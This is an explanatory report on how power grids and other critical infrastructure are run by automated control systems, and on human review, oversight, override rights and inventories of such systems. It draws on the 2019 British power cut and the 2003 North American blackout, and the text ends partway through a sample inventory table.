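# Public understanding of and trust in automated decision systems that run critical infrastructure

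## How a power grid is controlled automatically, and what it means to trust it

Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure endangers life or stops much of society, such as electricity, water, transport and communications. Automated decision systems run a large part of it. These are equipment or software that choose and carry out an action on infrastructure without a person approving it, such as a device that cuts off a damaged power line or one that brakes a train. Most follow rules that engineers fixed in advance, but a newer and smaller group uses models learned from data.

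The power grid depends on automated decision systems more than most infrastructure does, because some faults can wreck equipment or spread before a person could read an alarm.

### Supply, demand and frequency

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so power stations and batteries must always supply as much power as customers draw, plus what the lines lose as heat. In a conventional power station, steam, gas or water turns a heavy rotor, and magnetic forces keep all the rotors on one grid turning in step. Their speed sets the frequency, the rate at which the alternating current cycles, which is 60 times a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a training text from NERC, the corporation that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, compares each such network to one big machine that all the generators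 drive together. When customers draw more power than the stations supply, the difference comes from the rotors' energy of motion, so the rotors slow and the frequency falls. When customers draw less, the rotors speed up and the frequency rises.

Apart from brief local differences, frequency is the same everywhere on the grid. An instrument in any substation can therefore show whether the whole system has too much power or too little, without a data link to a control centre. Much of the automation described below relies on this.

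*Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) works through an example of how fast frequency falls. Thirty generators of 1,000 megawatts (MW) each serve a demand of 30,000 MW, about the average demand of Florida, and one of them fails. The rotors of the other 29 hold about 115 gigawatt-seconds of energy, and making up the missing 1,000 MW drains one gigawatt-second from them every second. Stored energy varies with the square of speed, so losing a little under 1% of the energy reduces the speed by a little under half a percent, and frequency drops from 60 to about 59.7 hertz in the first second. After about two seconds it falls below 59.5 hertz, the point at which devices in most of the United States start to disconnect customers. Motors also slow down and draw less power, but this extends the time to only about 2.2 seconds. If the grid lost 2,000 MW instead, frequency would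 reach 59.5 hertz in about one second.

Real grids are often larger than this one, and a larger grid slows more gradually after the same loss, but the example gives the right order of magnitude for a small system.

Voltage, the electrical pressure that pushes current through a wire, varies more from place to place. It can be too high around one city and normal around the next. Low voltage can stall motors and, in bad cases, black out a region. High voltage damages insulation, and equipment disconnects to prevent this, as happened in the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

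### What acts, and how fast

The fastest automatic controls are protection relays, which disconnect a line, generator or other equipment when a measurement passes a set limit. If a tree touches a line, for example, current surges. The relay compares the surge with its setting (the limit or delay that people chose in advance) and signals a circuit breaker to open. Most modern relays take about 5 milliseconds to make this decision, and some newer designs take 2, according to *Automatic Control Systems*, a white paper on research priorities for the US Department of Energy (Dagle and Schoenwald, 2021).

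A relay usually has measurements only from its own part of the grid, so it can act quickly but can't account for the effects of its action elsewhere. When one line opens, its power shifts to neighbouring lines, whose relays may then open those lines too, even though each relay is operating correctly by its own setting. Engineers call a chain of disconnections in which each one makes the next more likely a cascade.

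Generators have their own controls. A governor measures the generator's speed and, when it drops, lets in more steam or water in proportion to the drop, so that all the generators on the grid share the extra work. NERC compares it to a car's cruise control. Governors stop a fall in frequency but do not bring it back to normal. An automatic voltage regulator controls the voltage by changing the current in the generator's electromagnet.

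If governors and the energy in the rotors cannot stop the fall in frequency, automatic load shedding deliberately disconnects some customers to save the rest of the grid. Relays cut off a first block of customers at one frequency, and further blocks if the frequency keeps falling. Dagle and Schoenwald explain that the purpose is to act before power stations disconnect themselves to avoid damage from running too slowly, since losing them would deepen the shortage. The first stage comes at 59.5 hertz in most of the United States and at 59.3 in Texas. For Europe, the annex to the draft of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation establishing a network code on electricity emergency and restoration* (2016) put it at 49 hertz on the continent and 48.8 in Great Britain, with 5% of total demand to be disconnected in both cases. The law that followed, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196*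 (2017), has an annex on the same kind of scheme.

People choose these settings, and weigh the trade-offs, long before a relay acts on them. In the example that Denholm and colleagues use, setting the first stage at 59.3 hertz instead of 59.5 would give the grid about 3.5 seconds to recover before anyone lost power, rather than 2.2. It would also leave a smaller margin before the power stations' own protection acted.

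Some automatic schemes span great distances. Lines carry power from hydroelectric dams in the Pacific Northwest to California, and if a line fails under heavy load, the sudden shift of power could overload others across the western states. Engineers studied such events beforehand and programmed a scheme that cuts output at certain dams and switches off pumps on the California aqueduct. An electrical fault in one state can therefore stop water pumps in another without anyone giving the order at the time.

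The system operator, the organisation that keeps a whole grid or a large area of one in balance, does the slower work. Its software collects readings from power stations and from power lines that cross the area's border. About every four seconds, it calculates how far the area is out of balance, then signals selected generators to produce more or less. In America this is called automatic generation control. Europe has a close equivalent, though ENTSO-E (2016), the association of European system operators, describes a mixture in which a central controller instructs some reserves automatically and people call on others by hand.

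Dispatch software works over a longer period, choosing which power stations should run, and at what output, to meet expected demand at the lowest cost without overloading any line. The system operator's control-room staff supervise all of this. They replace reserves after a failure, redirect power around lines that are out of service and handle whatever the software does not cover.

| What acts | What it does | Typical time | Source |
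|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relay | Detects a fault and orders a circuit breaker to open | About 5 milliseconds to decide; the breaker needs a few cycles more, each about 17 milliseconds at 60 hertz | Dagle and Schoenwald |
| Automatic voltage regulator | Holds the voltage at a generator | Continuous, typically in less than a second | Dagle and Schoenwald |
| Automatic load shedding | Disconnects blocks of customers | Fractions of a second to seconds after frequency reaches the setting | NERC |
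| Generator governor | Stops a rise or fall in frequency | Starts within milliseconds to seconds; steadies the grid within about a minute | NERC |
| Automatic generation control | Returns frequency to normal | Recalculates about every 4 seconds; takes 1 to 10 minutes to have its effect | Dagle and Schoenwald; NERC |
| Dispatch software | Schedules power stations and reserves | About 10 minutes to hours | NERC |
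| Control-room operators | Adjust generation by hand, restore reserves, handle the unexpected | Minutes to hours | NERC |

The European stages have similar timing. *Types of balancing reserves in response to real-time imbalances*, a diagram from the German think tank Agora Energiewende, shows the first reserves responding within 30 seconds, the next taking over until about 15 minutes, and replacement reserves covering the rest of the hour.

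The controls in the upper rows of the table can work without those in the lower rows. If every communication link to the control centre failed, Dagle and Schoenwald expect that power stations would keep running at their last instructed output and that their governors would keep the grid stable, though the risk would grow with time. The grid can do without the control room for a few minutes more easily than any other part, even though the control room is the part that visitors and television crews see.

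### Fixed rules and learned models

None of the fast devices in the table needs artificial intelligence, and the early governor did not need electricity. Two metal balls spun on arms attached to the machine's shaft. As the shaft slowed, the balls dropped inward and moved a lever that opened the steam valve. Electronic sensors have largely replaced the balls, but the rule is the same. The governor is a closed-loop system, meaning it measures, decides and acts without waiting for a person.

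A fixed rule can be a formula as well as a lever. The imbalance that automatic generation control corrects has a name, area control error (ACE), and a definition. Leaving aside small corrections for meter and clock errors, it is

ACE = (actual flow − scheduled flow) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Flow here is the net power leaving the area in MW, so incoming power is negative. B is a fixed negative number that sets how much support the area must provide to the rest of the grid per tenth of a hertz. In an example from NERC, an area has bought 300 MW but is taking in 310, its B is −50, and frequency is slightly high at 60.01 hertz. The first bracket comes to −10 MW. The frequency term offsets 5 MW of this because the grid as a whole has a little power to spare. ACE is therefore −5 MW, which means the area should be generating 5 MW more. An engineer who has the readings can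 repeat this calculation years later and get the same answer.

In machine learning, engineers choose a goal and past data, and a training procedure adjusts thousands or millions of numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the data well, so nobody writes the resulting rule. Such a model may forecast demand or recognise a fault better than any formula, but even the people who built it may have no short explanation for a particular output. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that artificial intelligence on the grid could make harmful decisions that people have no way to understand or fix, and could behave erratically in emergencies unlike its training data.

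Control systems with fixed rules share that last weakness. A scheme like the one on the Pacific lines responds to events that engineers have studied in advance, and Dagle and Schoenwald name unfamiliar conditions as a central difficulty in designing any grid control. Fixed rules can also be hard to understand in combination. Thousands of relays, each easy to explain, can interact in ways that take investigators months to reconstruct. But investigators can hope to trace a failure under fixed rules to a setting that somebody chose and can change, whereas in a learned model they may find only a pattern in its numbers.

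Whether a system learned its rule is also separate from whether it acts without human approval. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, the system operator for most of Texas, presents machine learning in real-time operations as a source of insights and recommendations for its staff. That makes it an advisory system, meaning software that recommends an action for a person to take or refuse. An old-fashioned relay acts without human approval. IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, written by a committee of relay engineers, lists one use of neural networks within protection itself among "emerging applications", which is to detect faults that draw too little current for ordinary relays to pick up.

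Public discussion tends to confuse older automatic controls with artificial intelligence. Grids have operated by the second for as long as they have had governors, but RAND writes that artificial intelligence systems are creating a grid that "operates by the second", faster than human operators can respond. The trade publication Utility Dive reports researchers and vendors saying that artificial intelligence would make power system management fully autonomous in real time, though its fastest parts already are. The confusion is understandable because both kinds of system now run on computers and act without human approval, and the older kind never had a public launch at which anyone might have explained it. Vendors also have little to gain from pointing out how much simple mechanical governors could do.

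People who confuse automation with artificial intelligence may hear that "AI runs the grid" and fear equipment that has been in use for decades. If they hear that a utility (a company that delivers electricity, gas or water to customers) uses no AI, they may wrongly conclude that people make the decisions. The second mistake is more dangerous because it removes the reason to ask who chose the settings.

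Other infrastructure has the same mixture. On many railways, automatic train protection brakes a train that passes a stop signal or exceeds its permitted speed. Automatic controllers at waterworks start pumps when a tank runs low and adjust the dose of chlorine. Many modern airliners have flight controls that prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, while the collision-avoidance system normally issues an instruction to climb or descend, which the pilots carry out. In communications networks, routers send traffic around a broken cable, often before users notice a pause. Nearly all of these systems also follow fixed rules.

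### One kettle

An American electric kettle draws about 1.5 kilowatts. In the first instant after someone switches it on, the extra energy comes from the grid's spinning rotors. On the small grid in the example above, this would lower the frequency by less than half a millionth of a hertz per second, far too little for any governor to respond to. But governors do respond to the combined effect of thousands of kettles, ovens and air conditioners switching on and off. A million kettles at once would draw 1,500 MW, one and a half times the output of the power station whose failure left that grid two seconds to recover.

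A customer who boils a kettle notices it switch itself off, but not the automatic decisions that control the grid. Dispatch software has already arranged for enough power stations to be running, based on a demand forecast that included other households making breakfast. While the water heats, automatic generation control recalculates the area's power balance about sixty times, and voltage regulators hold the voltage steady enough for the kettle to heat at its normal rate. Relays at the power station, on each high-voltage line and at the substations compare current and voltage with their settings many times a second and leave the circuit connected.

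### Understanding, trust and warranted trust

The person with the kettle depends on all this equipment but cannot check any of it. Trust is a willingness to depend on a system or institution that one cannot check oneself. Public understanding, by contrast, is what people outside the industry know about what a system decides, how it can fail and who answers for it. It does not require calculating an area control error. A customer understands load shedding well enough for most civic purposes if she knows that relays may cut off power to her street to protect the rest of the region, that people set the limits, and which body to complain to.

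People who understand a system better do not always trust it more. Many people rely on the grid with no idea how it works, and an engineer who knows that a substation is badly maintained may trust it less than its customers do. Because trust can be too high as well as too low, the goal is warranted trust rather than more trust. Warranted trust matches how reliable, well governed and accountable the system is.

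It also matters whether people are trusting the device, the company or the regulator. Trusting a relay that sheds load at 59.5 hertz means expecting it to open at that frequency and no other. Trusting the utility means expecting that it installed the right setting, tests the relay, and had a defensible reason for the order in which neighbourhoods lose power. Trusting the regulator means expecting it to check all this and punish neglect. Denholm and colleagues note that in the United States NERC monitors and enforces compliance, and that organisations may face financial penalties if they fail to maintain the systems that hold frequency within tight limits. Any of these kinds of trust can be sound while another is misplaced. For example, a relay may work perfectly with a setting that the company got wrong, and a conscientious company may work under a regulator that never inspects anything.

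Everyday experience is a poor guide to which kind of trust is warranted. When load shedding works as designed, some customers lose power, and to them it looks like a failure. A broken load-shedding relay has no visible effect until the grid needs it, which may be years later, so on almost any day customers can't tell whether their grid has working emergency protection.

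## Working out which decisions a person can review in time, and what can replace review

Human review means that a person checks a particular decision before it takes effect. Some decisions on a power grid can't be reviewed because the harm would occur before anyone could read a screen. Others leave plenty of time, but the reviewer may lack the information or practice needed to use it. Human oversight is broader and covers all the ways people govern a system, including limits set beforehand and inspection afterwards. A utility that can't offer review of a relay's decisions can still offer oversight of them, and it should say clearly which it is promising.

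### Comparing the time available with the time a person needs

The method compares two estimates. One is the time before harm, which runs from the moment something goes wrong to the last moment the decision would still help. The other is the time a person needs to notice the problem, diagnose it and act, plus the time the action takes to work. If the person needs longer than the time before harm, review can't work, and more staff or better training won't change that. Both estimates are rough, so it is sensible to assume that the harm comes quickly and the person responds slowly.

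For a sudden loss of generation, the time before harm follows from a formula:

Initial fall in frequency = f0 × lost power ÷ (2 × stored kinetic energy)

Here f0 is the grid's normal frequency, and the stored kinetic energy is that of the spinning rotors. The formula includes a 2 because the rotors' speed falls by half the percentage that their energy does. Suppose a 50-hertz grid has 200 gigawatt-seconds of energy stored and suddenly loses 2 gigawatts of generation. Its frequency starts to fall by 50 × 2 ÷ (2 × 200), or 0.25 hertz every second. Load shedding in Britain starts at 48.8 hertz, 1.2 hertz below normal, so the frequency gets there in 4.8 seconds if nothing responds.

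In that time an operator would have to see the number moving, rule out a faulty instrument, choose which customers to disconnect and send the command. A very quick operator might take ten seconds each to notice, diagnose and act, but those 30 seconds are six times the time available. Even with half the loss and twice the stored energy, the frequency would reach 48.8 hertz in about 19 seconds, still too soon for that operator.

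Other decisions on the same grid allow far more time. Once load shedding has stopped the fall, waiting a few minutes before reconnecting customers does little more than lengthen their power cut slightly, so a person can first check that there is enough generation. The time available for review also depends on how long an action takes to work. North American operators can relieve an overloaded line by cutting back scheduled sales of power across it, but this usually takes effect 30 to 60 minutes after the order, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report on the 2003 blackout. Even if an operator decides within a minute, the relief may come too late.

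### The British power cut of 9 August 2019

A real event is a harder test of the method than a made-up grid. On the afternoon of 9 August 2019, lightning struck a high-voltage line north of London, and over the next minute and a half the British grid lost more generation than its reserves could replace. The times below come from National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), which the system operator wrote for the regulator.

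| Time after the lightning | What happened | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 seconds | Relays disconnected the line that the lightning had struck | Automatic |
| Within about 1 second | Hornsea wind farm cut its output by 737 MW, a steam turbine at Little Barford power station (244 MW) shut down, and about 500 MW of small generators disconnected | Automatic |
| 25 seconds | Reserves stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 hertz | Automatic |
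| From about half a minute | Control room called on 400 MW of slower reserves | People |
| 58 seconds | A gas turbine at Little Barford (210 MW) shut down | Automatic |
| 76 seconds | Frequency reached 48.8 hertz and load shedding began | Automatic |
| 85 seconds | Plant staff shut down a second gas turbine (187 MW) | People |
| 107 seconds | Control room began instructing generators to restore the frequency | People |
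| 4 minutes 42 seconds | Frequency returned to 50 hertz | Both |
| 5 to 44 minutes | Control room gave permission to reconnect customers, and local network companies did so | Mainly people |

The grid had about 210 GW-seconds of stored energy, and it had lost 1,131 MW before the last of the small generators disconnected. For that loss, the formula gives an initial fall in frequency of about 0.135 hertz per second. Many older small generators had relays set to disconnect them if frequency changed faster than 0.125 hertz per second, a setting intended to detect when a generator had been cut off from the main grid. In this case, the relays disconnected roughly 350 MW from a grid that was already short of power. By the same formula, a loss of 1,050 MW would have been enough to trigger them, and the system operator was holding reserves for 1,000 MW. The *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020)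 by Ofgem, the energy regulator, also describes the margin for error as narrow.

With 1,481 MW now missing, the formula gives just under seven seconds for the frequency to fall to 48.8 hertz, when customers would lose power. It actually took 76 seconds, because the formula leaves out everything that responds to the fall, including the batteries, generators and other automatic reserves that delivered at least 650 MW within about ten seconds. The formula is much better for judging whether people could have done the reserves' job, since it shows that anyone waiting for an instruction would have had about seven seconds to receive it.

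A person would have had much less than 76 seconds to review the load shedding, because for much of that time the frequency was steady or recovering, and nobody could have known that the gas turbine was about to shut down. The final fall took 18 seconds. Staff were already calling on slower reserves, which did not arrive in time.

People could have reviewed the earlier decision about how much reserve to hold. Ofgem found that the system operator counted the likely loss of small generators only at times of higher risk, such as bad weather, or when it judged this economic. Ofgem also identified a different fault, on a line in the north-east of England, that could have caused the grid to lose at least 1,600 MW that day. Identifying such a fault takes hours or days, and a sceptical colleague or regulator could have challenged the policy at any time in the preceding months.

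Load shedding disconnected 1,152,878 customers, whose combined demand was 931 MW by the system operator's count and 892 MW by the regulator's. Net demand on the high-voltage grid fell by only about 350 MW, which suggests that about 550 MW of small generation was lost at the same time. Some of it may have been on the circuits that the relays disconnected. Even so, the frequency was back above 48.8 hertz within a fifth of a second. *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?*, an academic commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre, suggests that load shedding arguably saved the system from complete collapse.

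Reconnection went less smoothly. The rules forbid local network companies to reconnect customers after load shedding until the system operator tells them to. Human review is sensible here because there are minutes to spare. Two companies under the same owner reconnected customers early, though nobody there had decided to defy the rule. Ofgem traced the breach to how they had configured their operational systems. In practice, software was making the decision without the human review the rules required. The companies paid £1.5 million between them.

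The railway was disrupted longest, although almost all of it kept its power supply. According to the *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) by the Office of Rail and Road, the rail regulator, 29 trains shut themselves down when the grid's frequency fell below 49 hertz. National Grid ESO had earlier put the number at about 60. Drivers restarted seven. The other 22 each needed a technician with a laptop, and the operating company had 18 technicians to send at first, some of them to hard-to-reach places. Passengers had to leave 30 trains, including two stuck behind the others, and 371 services did not run at all. The frequency was low for half a minute, but major delays lasted into the Sunday, according to the UK government's *GB Power System* (2019), though the rail regulator puts the return to full service within 24 hours.

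### What can stand in for review

Where a person can't check a decision in time, other safeguards have to replace that check. These safeguards differ a good deal in what they catch.

The most common substitute for real-time review is to approve settings in advance, when people have enough time to judge them. An engineer choosing a load-shedding frequency can study past failures, run calculations and ask a colleague to check them. This works if someone foresaw the event and the grid still resembles the one they studied. However, approving a setting doesn't show whether the device uses it. In 2019 a Scottish company disconnected 22 MW at 48.8 hertz, instead of starting its first stage at 48.5, because someone had entered the wrong value. Ofgem also suspected that some small generators had never adopted the 2010 and 2014 changes to settings in the industry's code, and that manufacturers had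 built other settings into equipment without the owners' knowledge.

A hard limit restricts what a controller may do, whatever it calculates. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) offers a proof of what one such limit guarantees. Software divides a shortage of electricity between two groups, one of which is vulnerable because it has medical or accessibility needs. At every step, the software keeps the fraction of demand that the vulnerable group loses to at most 1.2 times the fraction that everyone else loses. Mushkani concludes that the same limit must hold over the whole emergency, but this follows only if the two groups' demand rises and falls in proportion, a condition that the proof leaves out. Suppose that in the evening the vulnerable group wants 30 megawatt-hours and the others want 60, and both lose 20%. Overnight the vulnerable group wants 10 and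 the others want 60, and nobody loses anything. Over the whole period, the vulnerable group loses 6 of 40 megawatt-hours, or 15%, and the others lose 12 of 120, or 10%. The ratio is 1.5, although the software treated both groups equally at every step. People can rely on a hard limit for the exact quantity it restricts, but they may easily mistake that for the quantity they care about.

Trials can reveal behaviour that no one has written into a controller's settings. Engineers can use simulation to test the controller in emergencies too dangerous to stage on a real grid. They can also run it in shadow mode, where it receives live measurements and records what it would have done while operators keep making the decisions. A shadow trial is useful for finding false alarms and odd recommendations on ordinary days, but it can't show how the grid would respond to the controller's actions, because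 the controller takes none. The trial may also end before a real emergency occurs.

Simulation also depends on engineers choosing the right cases. Before the 2019 power cut, Hornsea's operator and its equipment manufacturer had modelled the wind farm's voltage control, found problems at its full planned output of 1,200 MW, and scheduled a software update for 13 August. On 9 August, with the farm producing 799 MW, the turbines' controllers became unstable after the lightning strike and two sections of the farm shut down. The earlier modelling had not predicted this at that output. The operator later told National Grid ESO that some of the farm's own connecting equipment was out of service that day, which had left its internal network weak. The same instability had also appeared about ten minutes before the lightning, without reducing output, and anyone watching the right measurement could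 have seen it then.

Companies can limit the harm from such surprises by widening a system's authority in stages. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, recommend this for GridOptions, an advisory system that a grid operator already uses in its control room. The tool suggests ways to relieve lines that are likely to overload within the next 24 hours, and the staff decide. The researchers would consider giving it more independence only after it has proved reliable, robust and explainable. Early stages reveal ordinary mistakes while people can still correct them easily, but not faults that appear only in rare conditions or once the system has more authority. Someone other than the owner also has to judge the evidence before each step. The Hornsea wind farm was being built up in stages, which probably kept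 the loss smaller than it would have been at full size. Yet Ofgem found that the system operator had relied heavily on the farm's own certificate that it met the rules. After the power cut, the system operator let the farm reconnect before anyone had finished finding the root cause.

Independent protection doesn't require anyone to have predicted the cause of a problem. A load-shedding relay measures the frequency itself, so it will respond to a shortage whether the cause is lightning, a failed power station or bad instructions from dispatch software. But a device that protects one machine may make things worse for the grid. At Little Barford, the steam turbine's control system compared three speed sensors and shut the turbine down when their readings differed. This was a sensible way to protect the turbine, but it took more generation off a grid that had just lost a wind farm. Protection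 devices that are independent of the control room may not be independent of each other, either. Thousands of them measure the same frequency, and many with the same setting can act at once, as those on the small generators and the trains did.

A manual fallback lets people carry on without the automatic system if they have enough time to act. It can't help with a fall in frequency that lasts seconds, and voltage can also change too quickly for manual switching, which was a problem in Spain in April 2025. Fallbacks are also easy to neglect. When Newcastle Airport lost power for 18 minutes in 2019, its standby generators took over smoothly. But at some water pumping stations the backup supply failed to connect automatically, which disrupted running water for several thousand customers.

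The remaining safeguard is to keep records that people can inspect afterwards. Inspecting them can reveal almost any mistake, including mistakes in all the other safeguards, but only after the harm, and only if the records are detailed enough. Most local network companies in Britain were recording generation every half hour, but the important events of 9 August took place within 90 seconds, so Ofgem could not establish with confidence which small generators had stopped, where, or why. It estimated that they lost 1,300 to 1,500 MW in total, possibly more than the large power stations lost.

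### The hardest cases and the least practice

Several of these safeguards still depend on a person taking over when the automation fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a weak point. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people slow or unreliable, but automate only the parts they know how to specify. The operator is left with the rest, which tends to be the unusual and difficult cases, and has less practice for handling them because the machine does the routine work. Without that practice, operators gradually lose their manual skill and the sense of how a plant is behaving that comes from controlling it hour after hour.

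Watching an automated system is a poor substitute for reviewing its decisions. Bainbridge drew on wartime and post-war research showing that even well-motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but she asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. She also pointed out that if a computer decides faster than a person can follow, and uses more information, the person can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Another of her conclusions was that the systems that fail least often may need the most spending on operator training, which is a problem for anyone who buys automation to save money. Simulators help with training, but instructors can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of.

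Recent research on control rooms largely accepts this diagnosis and looks for better ways to divide the work between operators and software. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a design in which the software warns the operator in advance when it has little confidence in its own next action, so that the operator isn't unprepared to take over. GridOptions offers several plans, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. Having to weigh the options is meant to keep operators from following the software blindly or ignoring it. A proposed addition would let them enter their own plan and compare it with the software's, which would give them some of the practice that Bainbridge feared they would lose.

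These remedies are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. Leyli-abadi and colleagues present a design framework but report no trial of whether operators who use it keep their skills or make better decisions. They acknowledge that the current version of GridOptions does not directly address learning or trust, and that it still needs a way to show how uncertain its suggestions are.

### When the display is wrong: North America, 2003

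Bainbridge asked who would notice a failed alarm, and twenty years later the problem arose in an Ohio control room. On 14 August 2003, a cascade of power failures spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and into Canada, leaving 50 million people without power. It began on the network of FirstEnergy, a utility whose operators relied on software to show and sound an alarm whenever something changed. They received no new alarms after 14:14, but to an operator, a failed alarm system looks much like a period with nothing to report. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) found that about an hour and a half passed before the operators began to suspect the software.

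At 15:05 one of FirstEnergy's main lines touched an overgrown tree, and its relays disconnected it. The same happened to a second line at 15:32 and a third at 15:41, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The third was by then carrying more than its normal rating, but none of the three had exceeded its emergency rating, the most that a line should carry even for a short time. The relays had worked as intended, but protecting the wider network now required a person to see the pattern and act on it.

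By the method described above, human review should have been possible, because 36 minutes separated the first line failure from the third. Operators could have disconnected some customers quickly, and the Task Force notes that they had the authority and responsibility to do so. *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports the Task Force's final conclusion that disconnecting part of the Cleveland area could have prevented the wider blackout. But the time a person needs includes the time to notice the problem, and the operators did not notice it. Northern Ohio also had few automatic schemes that could have acted for them.

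Callers from a neighbouring utility, a nuclear plant, the regional coordinators and FirstEnergy's own eastern control centre all gave FirstEnergy's operators relevant information. When the neighbouring utility reported a line disconnecting and reconnecting at 14:27, the operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant because nothing on his own system supported it. That was a reasonable way to treat an isolated phone call if his display was working. The regional coordinator that should have provided a second opinion was having trouble with its own analysis software until 15:41. The neighbouring utility had recognised that the third line was above its normal rating and, at 15:35, asked for a cut in scheduled power sales, but the line failed six minutes later, long before the cut could have taken effect.

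FirstEnergy's computer staff could have ended the confusion, but they didn't know that the alarm function had failed. They had restarted the main server by 15:08, and nobody in the control room told them about the alarm failure until 15:42. *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, the interim report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, criticises the company for having no procedure to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working. A fairly simple technical remedy is for the alarm software to send a signal every few seconds to a separate device, which sounds when the signal stops. Anyone assessing a control room can ask for a demonstration of this, and ask how an operator would tell a live screen from a frozen one.

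### Sharing control, and the right to override

Most proposals for giving people more control over automated decisions either address how operators work with the software or would give power to people outside the company.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues belong to the first group. They describe three ways of dividing the work: the software informs and the person acts; both can act and keep each other informed; or the software runs whole tasks that the person starts and coordinates. They stress that the right choice depends on the situation, which fits the comparison of times. A plan for tomorrow's overloaded lines leaves hours for discussion. The framework is less convincing about emergencies. It has a regulatory officer check decisions against agreed standards, which would add another person's reading time when there may already be too little. And if fully automatic control breaks down, it relies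 on the operators Bainbridge was worried about to step in and control things in fine detail.

Mushkani would go further and give the public a formal right to override a system. Duty engineers could pause it for up to four hours if there were an immediate danger. A municipal official could pause it for up to 72 hours if measurements showed, for example, that one group was bearing too much of the harm, and a civic board with community members could do so for up to 30 days. Any resident could ask for an override. During any override, the system would have to switch to a simpler mode that engineers had tested beforehand, and the public would receive a notice and a report.

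The requirement for a tested fallback is the best part of this proposal, because it means an algorithm can be stopped without stopping the service. The evidence for the rest is weaker. In a simulated day of electricity shortages, the override cut the ratio of harm between vulnerable and other customers from 5.61 to 0.69 without increasing the total amount of electricity withheld. But Mushkani had given the original controller cost weights that put the vulnerable group at a disadvantage, so the result mainly shows that a fairness rule can correct an unfairness that the designer put there. The simulation also moved in steps of 15 minutes, so it is informative about planned, rotating power cuts but not about relays that shed load in a fraction of a second. It is also unclear who decides. Mushkani's policy reserves the longer pauses for an official or a board, but the published algorithm applies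 the fallback as soon as a measurement crosses its threshold, which makes the override another automated decision system.

Overriding an automated decision can also do harm. The 22 trains that needed technicians in 2019 were running newer software than the seven that drivers restarted. Siemens, the manufacturer, had realised that a driver could clear a shutdown by resetting the train from its battery without knowing the cause. If the cause was a damaged component, restoring power might start a fire or electrocute someone. The new software therefore prevented drivers from clearing shutdowns caused by certain conditions, including low supply frequency.

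Siemens now accepts that overriding a low-frequency shutdown should not have required a technician. The Office of Rail and Road explains that the shutdown appears to exist to keep the train from interfering with signalling circuits, and that the danger ends when the frequency returns to normal. Siemens had a sound reason for restricting the override, but low frequency was the wrong fault to apply it to because it affects every train at once. Most of the other conditions arise on one train at a time, so a technician can deal with them.

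Similarly, if someone in the grid control room had blocked the load-shedding relays at 48.8 hertz to check whether they were right, the frequency would have kept falling, with the automatic reserves already used up. When staff at Little Barford shut down the second gas turbine because of dangerous steam pressure, they protected the plant but took another 187 MW from the grid nine seconds after it had started disconnecting customers. They were probably right, but they could see the steam pressure and not the whole system. Ofgem thought the early reconnection of customers could have jeopardised the recovery, and a person acting out of sympathy could have made the same mistake. Unlike a household overriding its thermostat, which mostly affects itself, an operator who overrides a relay may affect a whole country.

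In Ohio, the harm came from operators who had the authority to act and didn't use it, so these cases don't justify a general rule against intervening. An override is worth having when the person has time, has information the device lacks, and can put the system into a known safe state. Many decisions about reserves, settings and the order in which neighbourhoods lose power meet those conditions, but few relay decisions do. The rail regulator asked Siemens to check every condition that could cause a permanent shutdown of the trains. Siemens also began developing a software change so that a drop in frequency would no longer leave a train waiting for a technician.

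## Finding out which systems a utility runs and whether their decisions can be reconstructed

Setting limits on an automated decision system, or arranging a fallback for it, requires knowing that it exists. Some owners of small British generators may not have known their own equipment's settings in 2019, and regulators can know even less. In September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission wrote that the extent to which the utilities it oversees use artificial intelligence "remains unclear", according to Utility Dive.

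An inventory is a list of a utility's automatic and advisory systems, with enough detail about each for an outsider to ask useful questions.

### Drawing up an inventory

To list its automated systems, a utility does better to start with the devices and programs that can open a circuit breaker, change a generator's output or cut off a customer without anyone's approval. It can then work backwards to the software that sends them instructions, and add the advisory systems that staff rely on. Starting by asking each department what AI it uses will produce a poor list, because staff disagree about what counts as AI and most of the fastest equipment on the grid contains none.

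Purchasing records will show systems that this search misses. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), describes how a utility may build a model itself, buy one, buy a tool that contains one, or install a device, such as a smart meter, that runs one. Small utilities tend to buy, and they often lack the bargaining power to make a supplier change its product. The supplier may be another utility. Dairyland Power Cooperative, for example, built a private text-generation system called VoltWrite and now offers it to other rural cooperatives.

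Suppliers are also hurrying to add AI to their existing products, so a routine software update can put a learned model into a tool that had none. A purchase contract can require the supplier to announce such changes in advance.

Each entry should give the system's purpose, whether it is advisory or closed-loop, its supplier, the data it uses, its limits, the person responsible, the fallback and the records it keeps. Whether it is advisory or closed-loop is the easiest to get wrong. Emerald AI, for example, sells software that passes a utility's requests for lower demand to data centres. It told Utility Dive that utilities "retain full dispatch authority", and also that the two sides agree in advance on the size, notice and duration of any reduction. An inventory would have to record whether a person approves each reduction or has only approved the terms. If a person has only approved the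 terms, the system is closed-loop, even if everyone involved calls it coordination.

The sample entry below is for an invented North American utility with a peak demand of 3,000 MW.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Automatic load shedding, first stage: 30 relays, each at a different substation |
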